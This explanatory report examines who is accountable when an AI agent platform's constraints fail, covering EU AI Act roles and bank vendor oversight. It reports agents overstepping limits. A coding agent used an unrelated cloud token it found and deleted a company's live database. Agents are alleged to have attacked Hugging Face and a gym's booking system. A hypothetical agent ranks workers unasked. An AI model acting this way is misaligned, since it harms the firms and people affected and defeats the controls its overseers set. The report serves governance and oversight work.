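# Who is accountable when a third-party AI agent platform's constraints fail

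## The companies behind an agent and the constraints each controls

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions through software tools with little human involvement in each step. For example, an agent can look up a customer's order, apply the refund policy and send the money, while a chatbot only explains the policy. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists refunds among the ordinary work of customer-service agents, and describes other agents that rank job applicants, pay invoices and deploy code. A business that wants such an agent can buy a platform from one company that runs on another company's language model.

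These agents work under constraints, which are any limits meant to stop unwanted actions, such as a spending limit, a block on certain files, or a required human approval. When a constraint fails and somebody loses money, data or a right, a regulator, a court and a contract may each assign responsibility to a different company.

### Four positions in the chain

The model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the underlying AI model and supplies access to it. The agent platform vendor sells the software a business uses to build its agent, connect it to tools, set its limits and run it. Examples include Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The deploying firm uses the agent for its own purposes. The affected person bears the consequences, often without having dealt with the other three. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an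 Australian case in which a man's agent allegedly broke into a gym's booking software and gave him someone else's place in a full fitness class. A deploying firm can also be harmed if its agent gives away its money.

A few developers supply the models for many agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, and nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Nine let the customer choose which developer's model to use. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's. A firm that builds on Breeze therefore depends on OpenAI's training choices, though it may have no contract with OpenAI.

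Staufer and colleagues call this sort of agent a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of which fully controls or sees the other's part. The vendor cannot foresee every use, and the deploying firm cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), several businesses may also adapt the same model, in sequence or in parallel, and none of them has a complete picture of the system. EU law reflects part of this division. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, the model and the system built on it, and that the duties for each may fall on different companies. The AI Act's own roles, provider and deployer, do not correspond exactly to the four positions here.

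One company can hold several positions. OpenAI trains models, sells AgentKit, a tool for building agents, and runs agents of its own. A retailer with enough engineers can write the platform software itself and buy only the model. In November 2026 California's attorney general was suing OpenAI over agents it had both built and run. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that the state alleges 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

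Four positions can also be too few, since a cloud company may host the model and a contractor may assemble the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from a scheme that distributes 247 control objectives across five roles. For any failure, what a company did for that agent matters more than what it usually sells.

### The constraints, layer by layer

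Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. A guardrail is a constraint supplied as a product feature, usually a filter or check around the model. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the harness from the platform, using "platform" to mean only the commercial channel that delivers the agent. The vendor of a bought platform usually supplies the harness too, and the deploying firm sets which tools the agent may use, which actions need approval, what its credentials can access and how long session records are kept.

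Control is often split within a single constraint, with one company writing the rule and another writing the code that applies it.

| Constraint | Who can change it | Who can see it working |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Model developer | Model developer, through its tests; the others see only the agent's behaviour |
| Tool permissions and spending limits | Deploying firm sets the rule; vendor maintains the software that enforces it | Both, if the platform logs each check |
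| Filters | Vendor or model developer builds them; deploying firm may switch them on and adjust them | Whoever runs the filter; deploying firm through logs |
| Approval steps | Deploying firm sets the trigger; vendor's code makes the agent wait | Approvers, but only for requests that reach them |
| Logs | Vendor determines what the platform can record; deploying firm may set how long to keep it | Vendor, and deploying firm as far as the vendor gives access |
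| Credentials | Deploying firm and whoever issues them | Deploying firm and the owner of the system they open |
| Staff oversight | Deploying firm | Deploying firm |

The affected person can normally see none of this.

The model developer controls what a model is trained to refuse and when it is trained to stop and ask. Anthropic says it puts its model Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. It reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. The developer is best placed to handle some risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model reproducing sensitive training data, which the developer can limit more reliably than downstream builders each working separately. But the developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once the model is part of a particular agent with particular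 tools, and it does not know details such as a given retailer's refund threshold.

That threshold can enter the agent as an instruction or as an enforced rule. In Anthropic's example of an instruction, the harness includes an instruction for Claude to flag any expense over $100, and the limit holds only if the model follows it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells enforced rules as part of its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, where a gateway outside the agent's code checks each tool call against the customer's rules before letting it through. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a customer's security, compliance and operations teams can write those rules without changing the agent, so people who didn't build the agent may be able to loosen its limits.

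AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses refunds as its example of Cedar, the language in which AgentCore stores its rules. Only a user named John may process refunds, and the stated requirement is a limit of $500 or less. The sample code permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The slip is harmless, but it shows that the rule a gateway applies can differ from the sentence a manager approves, so somebody has to compare them. AgentCore also lets teams write rules in ordinary language, which it converts to Cedar.

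AWS advertises enforcement that stays reliable however the customer builds the agent, but that assurance covers only actions that go through the gateway. Whether the agent can reach the same system another way depends largely on credentials, the passwords and tokens that give access to other software. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from the firm Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent came across a token for the company's cloud provider in a file that had nothing to do with its task. With that token it deleted the storage volume containing PocketOS's live database. At least four companies had some control over the conditions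 that allowed the deletion: Anthropic trained the model, Cursor supplied the agent, PocketOS provided the environment it worked in, and the cloud provider accepted the token.

Filters check an agent's inputs and outputs and block content such as harmful material or personal data. AgentCore can apply them at the same gateway as the permissions, and it logs every evaluation, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Staufer and colleagues found that platforms such as Zapier, Salesforce and AgentKit generally offered guardrails as optional modules and published little about any built-in protection, so a deploying firm may be wrong to assume that its platform filters by default.

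An approval step makes the agent wait until a person agrees. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes AgentCore rules that require a recorded human approval before a significant action, or that block the next purchase once an agent has used up its budget for the session. Approvers are unlikely to notice when an approval step stops working, because they receive no requests, just as they would if the agent had done nothing that needed approval. Even when the step works, Anthropic observes that people sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and its coding product now lets users approve a whole plan at once.

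Microsoft's customers had set up a policy to keep Copilot Chat, an office assistant rather than a full agent, away from emails and files with certain confidentiality labels. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* describes how a code error let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway and summarise such emails for users. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026); Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. The customers controlled the policy, but only Microsoft could repair the code that was supposed to apply it.

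Logs mainly serve to check whether the other limits held. Twelve of the 30 agents in the index offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage cap. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. Liu adds that in long sessions the harness condenses earlier steps to fit the model's working memory, and that if the vendor's method of condensing is opaque, an auditor may struggle to reconstruct what information was available to the model when it acted.

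The customer's staff are the last constraint on an agent, and they too depend on the vendor. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition for AI security, makes the customer of an agent platform responsible for setting the workflows, the boundaries and the rules for calling in a human, and the vendor responsible for supplying the override mechanism and the dashboards. An override policy is of little use if the platform's controls are too crude to carry it out, and Staufer and colleagues found business platforms where customers could only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

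CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) aims to have companies agree on exactly one accountable party for each activity before anything goes wrong. Its example is an agent that negotiates supplier contracts for a financial firm. The platform vendor is accountable for the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer for the guardrails, and the firm for the business rules behind them. The framework is useful for dividing up work, but it is weakest for the most autonomous agents, where the vendor and application developer share accountability. As a voluntary industry scheme, it also doesn't decide what a company owes to a regulator or an injured person.

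### Three questions inside "who is accountable?"

Asking which company is accountable can mean asking who owed a legal duty to a regulator, who must compensate the person harmed, or who bears the cost after the companies settle among themselves. People confuse these questions, but their answers can differ.

A regulator acts against the company that has a duty under a statute. The regulator may be able to fine that company even if no injured person makes a claim, but the fine does not in itself compensate anyone.

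A person harmed by an AI agent may be able to seek compensation from several companies. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that US product liability law lets anyone harmed by a product claim against any company in its supply chain. If a court treats the agent as a service, it usually asks whether the company used reasonable care. Gabison and Xian argue that a business that delegates work to an agent could be liable for selecting it carelessly or failing to supervise it.

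Who finally bears the cost depends on contracts. A company that has paid the injured person may be able to recover the money from a supplier, unless a contract term such as a liability cap prevents this. Gabison and Xian favour letting contracts allocate the cost, because suppliers cannot anticipate how customers will use an agent, but they add that legislators and courts must first clarify the underlying rights.

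The company that breaches a regulatory duty, the company that owes compensation and the company that ultimately pays it can all be different. In a hypothetical case, a lender's agent sends a borrower's file to a stranger because a filter on the platform failed. The data protection authority fines the lender, which was responsible for the borrower's data. The borrower successfully sues the platform vendor for selling defective software. The model developer, which licensed the filter to the vendor, then reimburses the vendor because their contract covers losses of this kind.

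The California suit shows that two of the questions can have different answers. The state is suing OpenAI, but the company whose systems were hacked pays for the cleanup, as PYMNTS notes. A penalty paid to California would not reimburse that company.

### A running example: the refund agent

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The retailer built the agent on a vendor's platform, which runs on a model that a third company developed. The platform should hold any refund above €100 until a person approves it.

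After the vendor updates the platform, the hold stops working, and the agent issues 6,000 unjustified refunds without human approval. They average €200 each, so the retailer loses €1.2 million.

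## Working out who is provider and who is deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns most of its duties to two roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, which are those intended for use in one of the sensitive areas the Act lists or as safety components of regulated products.

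A firm that uses a vendor's agent platform can be the provider, and not just the deployer as it would usually expect, if it built the agent itself on the platform or later changes what the agent does. It can settle most cases by asking, in order, whether the agent is an AI system, what its purpose is, whether that purpose is high-risk, who markets the agent or puts it into service under their own name, and whether anyone has changed it since.

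### From the agent's purpose to the company's role

An agent built on a language model is almost certainly an AI system under the Act, whose definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording, as it stands after the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that changed parts of the Act. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats a typical agent as an AI system that contains a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do many different tasks, such as GPT or Claude. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU, including American vendors, if somebody uses the agent's output in the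 EU.

The agent's purpose is the use its provider intends, and the evidence for it includes the provider's sales material, instructions and technical documentation, so a buyer has to read the vendor's website as well as its contract. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents its system as suitable for almost anything, and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, has a high-risk system. A single sentence excluding those uses in the terms of service won't change that if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. On this reading, a vendor could not avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding recruitment in its usage policy if it also offered customers a ready-made template for a hiring agent.

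Most high-risk business agents will be classified that way because of the Act's list of sensitive areas. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under the draft guidelines, a high-risk agent remains high-risk even if a person approves each decision, because human involvement doesn't affect classification. A vendor also can't avoid the classification by splitting one hiring agent into several smaller ones, because the Commission would assess them together if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

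An exemption covers systems that fall in a listed area but don't materially influence a decision. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives sorting documents and rearranging information as examples. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate a person automatically. A provider that relies on it must document its reasons before marketing the system, and an authority that disagrees can require corrective measures. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

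The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk. According to Nannini and colleagues, a customer-service agent triggers transparency duties but becomes high-risk only if it is part of decisions on credit or insurance. This matters for the €1.2 million because the Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. If the refund agent is not high-risk, the failure of the €100 approval hold breaches none of the Act's oversight rules, whichever company caused it.

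It still matters who the provider is, because Article 50 gives providers and deployers different transparency duties. Providers must make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI system and must add machine-readable marks to generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). Deployers must disclose deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest and the use of emotion recognition, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. The provider of a refund agent is therefore mainly responsible for making sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

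If the retailer developed the refund agent on the platform and runs it under its own name, it is likely to be both provider and deployer of that agent, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. If the retailer switched on a finished refund agent sold under the vendor's brand, the vendor is the provider. Many real cases lie in between, with the customer writing instructions, connecting tools and setting limits on a half-finished product. The Act doesn't specify how much of this counts as developing a system.

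### What each company must do

The model developer has duties as provider of the general-purpose model. It must document the model and give information to companies that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer has further duties, including managing risks from the model's use in agents. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. These duties concern the model in general, and the developer is the provider of a bank's lending agent or a retailer's hiring agent only if it also markets that agent under its own name.

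The provider of a high-risk agent must show that the whole system meets the Act's requirements. These include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, according to Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. The provider demonstrates compliance through a conformity assessment, which an outside body must carry out for some systems. The Act, as quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider to put its name on the system or its documentation, so a buyer can at least find out which company claims the role. The provider must also run a quality management system, keep monitoring the agent after the sale and report serious incidents.

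Article 26 gives the deployer of a high-risk agent a shorter list of duties than the provider. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, support those people, look after the quality of the input data and monitor how the agent runs. If a risk appears, the deployer must inform those concerned and suspend use, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). It must keep logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's plain-language summary, *Article 26*. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at the workplace, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

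A deployer's first duty is to follow the provider's instructions, so accountability for a failed constraint depends partly on those instructions. Suppose a vendor's instructions for a hiring agent require a person to review every rejection. If the deploying firm turns the review off, it breaches its own duty, even though the platform allows this. If the firm leaves the review on and a platform update disables it, the provider's system may no longer meet the oversight requirement. The deploying firm still has to monitor the agent, though, and if it doesn't notice the change for two months, a regulator could ask why.

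Some platforms make the deployer's duties hard to carry out. A firm can't keep logs that the vendor doesn't hand over, and the Act limits the logging duty to logs under the deployer's control. If customers can only stop every agent at once, suspending a risky hiring agent would also shut down the one that handles refunds. A buyer who wants a high-risk agent should check for these limits before signing, since the duty to suspend use falls on the buyer, not the vendor.

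### Rebranding or modifying a high-risk agent

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it, or changes its purpose. For example, a staffing agency that buys a CV-ranking agent and offers it to clients under the agency's own name becomes the provider, even if it wrote none of the software. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* quotes the rule, which lets the agency and the vendor allocate the obligations differently by contract. The Act doesn't give that option in the other two situations.

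Substantial modification is harder to recognise. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Schnurr's example is a retailer that buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, in which case the retailer would become the provider and need a new conformity assessment.

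He finds smaller changes less clear. The retailer might extend the ranking from shop jobs to every vacancy, or periodically retrain the system on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for some groups. It might also change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, using only the vendor's settings. The last case should worry anyone who runs agents on a bought platform, because customers of these platforms mostly just change settings.

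Schnurr proposes that official guidance should list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails, altered safety thresholds and new arrangements for human oversight. If the Commission adopts something similar, a firm that loosens a limit on its hiring agent could take on the provider's duties.

How much a customer can change depends largely on the range of settings the vendor's conformity assessment covered. Customers are free to use any settings within that range, but whoever goes outside it bears the cost of a new assessment. Schnurr therefore describes the breadth of the assessment as a strategic choice for providers. A customer should have the assessed range in writing before changing anything on a high-risk agent.

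When a vendor replaces an agent's underlying model with a newer version and the agent's accuracy changes significantly, the vendor remains the provider but may need a new assessment, unless the first one allowed for the replacement. EU product rules already treat some software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Schnurr would also exempt routine updates from the modification rules. He raises the possibility of a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial change.

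The rules work worst where systems from several vendors use one another's outputs. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward alarms may become less reliable because their vendor validated them against the old scores. The combined risk has changed, but no single change was substantial, so nobody becomes a new provider under Article 25.

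### Using a general-purpose system for recruitment

A company also becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a system in a way that makes it high-risk when it wasn't before, even without any technical change. In Schnurr's clearest case, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a CV filter on it. The filter sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk area, so the company is now the provider of a high-risk system. It must show that the filter meets the Act's requirements, even though it didn't train the model and can't inspect it.

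Now suppose the company licenses the same system as an office assistant for all its staff. The HR team still screens and ranks applicants by hand, but some members use the assistant to summarise CVs, and others ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees systematically. Nobody decided to deploy a recruitment system, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider. He sees the same difficulty at a university whose teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark students' answers by hand.

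The exemption for preparatory work may cover some of these uses but not others. Summarising a transcript looks like preparation, but comparing named candidates on their skills looks more like profiling, which the exemption doesn't cover. The person reading the comparison may also simply follow its ranking. A firm that wants to remain a deployer would be wise to forbid such comparisons in its general assistant and check whether staff comply. This is a cautious reading of unsettled law, but following it costs little compared with a conformity assessment.

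Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems, against the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, and companies like these would benefit from a high threshold. His worry is still reasonable, since a small firm shouldn't have to assess a chat assistant because one recruiter pasted a CV into it. But a high threshold would disadvantage applicants, who can lose a job through an informal comparison just as they can through a purpose-built filter.

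The vendor's marketing may determine who is the provider before the customer does anything. Schnurr assumes that the general system was not high-risk when the company licensed it. Under the Commission's draft, a system would already be high-risk if its vendor advertised it for every kind of office work without consistently excluding recruitment. The vendor would then be its provider, and the company whose HR staff use it would be a deployer. If the vendor clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials, a customer that uses the system for recruitment could become the provider instead. Two firms could therefore use equally capable assistants in the same way and have different roles because of what their vendors wrote.

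### When the agent's own behaviour creates the high-risk use

In all the cases so far, somebody at the company chose what to do with the system, but an agent can also move into a listed area by itself. For example, a warehouse might ask a general office agent to fill next week's shifts. The agent, which has access to the personnel files, could then start scoring workers by past attendance and giving the best shifts to the highest scorers. A product sold for evaluating workers this way would very likely count as high-risk, but here no company intended that use.

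Schnurr argues that the rule on changed purposes is "not well-suited" to such systems, because their effective purpose comes from their own behaviour rather than from a deployment decision. The rule, in Article 25, covers a company that modified the intended purpose, but the warehouse modified nothing, and the vendor may never have mentioned shift planning. He asks the Commission to clarify how responsibility should be divided in such cases between the agent's provider and the firm in whose environment it acts.

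Under the draft classification guidelines, a vendor that sells a broadly capable agent without consistent limits on its use may already have a high-risk system, particularly where the high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ranking workers is foreseeable in an agent that plans work and can read personnel files. But the draft doesn't resolve the case where the vendor clearly and consistently excluded employment decisions and the customer never asked for any. Until the Commission or a court resolves it, the deploying firm's best protection is to limit what the agent can access, for example by withholding attendance records so that it can't rank people by them.

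An agent's behaviour can change while it runs, for example because it accumulates memories or adjusts to feedback. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Under the Act's rules on modification, a system that goes on learning after its sale needs no new assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and documented. But a provider that can't trace how its agent's behaviour has shifted can't show that the shift was one of those changes, or that the agent it assessed is still the agent in use.

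No court has tested this argument, and it concerns only high-risk agents that are impossible to trace. But if it is right, better paperwork won't make such an agent compliant, and a customer that has become the provider through Article 25 cannot fix the problem without the vendor. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The same inventory would help the warehouse by showing that the shift planner can open personnel files.

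### What vendors and suppliers owe the new provider

When Article 25 makes a customer the provider, the vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the customer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, makes this duty more specific. Where relevant, the vendor must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing. The information about known failure modes may be the most useful of these to a company whose guardrail is failing.

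The vendor owes the customer none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion also helps to keep the vendor's own product out of the high-risk class. The company that built the CV filter could then have all of the provider's duties and no right to the documents it needs. A buyer planning anything near recruitment, credit or education should look for this exclusion before building.

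The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added "model" to the list, so a vendor that sells a hiring agent running on Claude needs such an agreement with Anthropic. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule therefore requires a company that downloads an open model for its hiring agent to have a written agreement with a developer it may never have dealt with.

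The cooperation rules still have two gaps. Schnurr found no direct duty on customers to tell the vendor when they modify its system, and a vendor with thousands of customers is unlikely to discover this on its own. It is also unclear whether a vendor that has excluded high-risk uses, and so has no duty to cooperate, must still help as a supplier when a customer builds its product into a high-risk system. The final text of the Omnibus, which appeared after Schnurr wrote, does not settle this question because it still contains no exclusion for suppliers.

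The Omnibus also added breaches of both duties to the offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower figure. Previously, the Act set no specific fine for failing to cooperate, so vendors had less reason to take that duty seriously.

### Dates and unfinished guidance

Much of this is not yet in force. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 25 and 26, largely because the technical standards were late.

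| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in the listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems covered by product safety law |
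| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Buyers may overlook the exemption for older systems. If a vendor lawfully sold the first copy of a high-risk agent before the relevant date, the high-risk rules don't apply to that agent, or to later copies of it, until its design changes significantly. The exception is agents for public authorities, which must comply by the 2030 date. A firm could therefore buy a hiring agent in 2028 for which neither it nor the vendor has any high-risk duties. But vendors often replace the models under their agents, so it will matter a good deal whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

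The guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which will explain the three situations in Article 25, were still in preparation when the draft came out. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists separate guidelines on substantial modification as planned. By contrast, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and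 deployers of AI systems* (2026) are final.

There is very little official material on agents in particular. On its page about them, the Commission describes its thinking as "only preliminary", and the Omnibus mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out that month and that the others were still in development. A company that decides on its role today should write down its reasons and expect to revisit them.

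### Who enforces the Act, and where the fines go

If a hiring agent makes a bad decision, the Commission may question the developer of the underlying model while a national authority questions the platform vendor and the employer. The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models and most agents whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, such as an agent that OpenAI builds on GPT and sells itself. If a separate platform vendor is the provider of an agent that runs on GPT, a national authority is normally responsible for it. Deploying firms also answer to national authorities, unless they belong to the provider's group.

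Fines under the Act don't compensate anyone either. The AI Office's fines go into the EU's general budget. An applicant whom a hiring agent wrongly rejected can complain to the authority, which may lead to an order or a fine, but the Act provides no damages. It leaves consumer protection and product safety law in place, and compensation has to come from other rules, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive. The retailer with the refund agent would likewise need its contract or another legal claim to recover any of the €1.2 million.

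## Vetting and supervising the platform vendor: what financial regulators ask

The AI Act gives a buyer little help in comparing platforms or checking on one after the purchase, so a company that knows its role under the Act can still choose a bad vendor. Banking has the most developed practice for this, because banks have long relied on outside technology companies and regulators examine how they do it. Under this practice, called third-party risk management, a firm selects, contracts with, monitors and eventually leaves its suppliers, and stays responsible for what they do on its behalf.

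The main US text is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC (which insures bank deposits) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks). In September 2026 these three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a less detailed replacement, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises in *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The public can comment until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies will withdraw the 2023 guidance only when the new one is final.

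Both versions keep the principle that matters most for accountability. The 2023 guidance says that using a supplier "does not diminish or remove" a bank's responsibility to carry out its activities safely and lawfully. For example, US law requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised electronic transfer. If the bank's agent closes such reports without an investigation because a vendor's update broke an approval step, the bank has broken that law. The bank may have a claim against the vendor, but the regulator can act before that claim is resolved.

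Bank examiners don't supervise the retailer with the refund agent, but it can still ask a platform vendor the same questions banks do. A vendor that already sells to banks is likely to have some of the answers ready.

### The five stages, applied to an agent platform

*Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (regreport.info, 2023) lists the stages of a supplier relationship that the 2023 guidance covers: planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination. A bank should put more work into each stage when the supplier supports a critical activity, meaning one that could expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier fails, or that has a large effect on customers or on the bank's finances. Using an agent to pay out money could qualify even if the software is cheap.

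A bank might want its own version of the refund agent to reimburse customers for disputed fees. The platform should hold any refund above $100 until an employee approves it.

In the planning stage, before it chooses a vendor, the bank considers why it wants the arrangement, what could go wrong, how it would affect customers and whether it has the staff to oversee the supplier. For an agent, the most useful result is a written list of what it may and may not do. For example, the agent may read fee records and refund up to $100 by itself, but it may not change an address or close an account. Without that list, nobody can say later whether a constraint failed or never existed. It also costs the bank least to decide at this stage that a chatbot that drafts refunds for employees would be enough.

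During due diligence, the bank examines the vendor's finances, experience, legal compliance, information security, resilience, incident reporting and reliance on subcontractors. An agent platform's most important subcontractor is usually the model developer. The bank should find out whose model the agent runs on and whether the vendor can replace that model without asking the bank. It also needs to know which guardrails are on by default, what the platform logs, and whether the bank can stop one agent without stopping them all. Vendors publish little about much of this, so the bank has to ask them and then test the answers about constraints.

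A vendor with a good product may still answer a bank's questions poorly. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), written with three other trade groups, reports that many smaller vendors don't know what regulators require banks to ask. If a vendor can't or won't answer, the 2023 guidance lets the bank look for other evidence, add its own controls, accept the risk or choose another vendor.

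The guidance lists many subjects for the contract to cover, including performance measures, audit rights, notice of incidents, subcontracting, liability and termination. A bank has most influence over the vendor before it signs, so it should fix any gaps found in due diligence then. For an agent platform, the bank most needs access to the logs and advance notice when the vendor changes the model or the code behind an approval step. Without the logs, it will struggle to monitor the vendor after signing.

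The bank monitors the vendor throughout the relationship and may do so periodically or continuously. A yearly review of the vendor's reports is poorly suited to an agent platform, because the vendor may update the model or the harness any week. The trade groups also report that one-off checks have become less effective on their own as technology changes faster.

A better check for the refund agent is to compare refunds above $100 with employee approvals every day. If a refund has no matching approval, the hold has failed. If the retailer's agent issued its 6,000 unjustified refunds evenly over 60 days, a daily comparison would have revealed the failure after a loss of about €20,000 instead of €1.2 million. The refund records should come from the firm's own payment system, because the fault that disables the hold might also affect the platform's logs.

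A bank needs a plan for ending the contract before it wants to leave. Under the guidance, it considers whether it would move the work to another supplier, bring it in-house or stop it, and what would happen to its data and customers. When the contract covers an agent, the bank also has to revoke every credential the agent holds, because a forgotten token can still give access to the bank's systems after the contract ends. It should export its rules and logs while it still has access to the platform. Some employees must still know how to handle refunds by hand, in case the bank has to switch the agent off at short notice.

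### Where agents fit in the 2026 guidance

Banks also have guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on a quantitative model that is wrong or misused. The same three agencies revised it in April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces the revision. It covers vendor products, including how to validate them, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for validating vendor models as streamlined. But the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

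The guidance covers a statistical model that a bank buys from a vendor to score loan applicants, but not an agent it buys to read the scores and decide what to do with the applications, even though the agent can do more damage. The agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which could lead to guidance later. A participant in the roundtable behind the trade groups' paper cited the exclusion as the kind of change that could weaken banks' oversight of suppliers.

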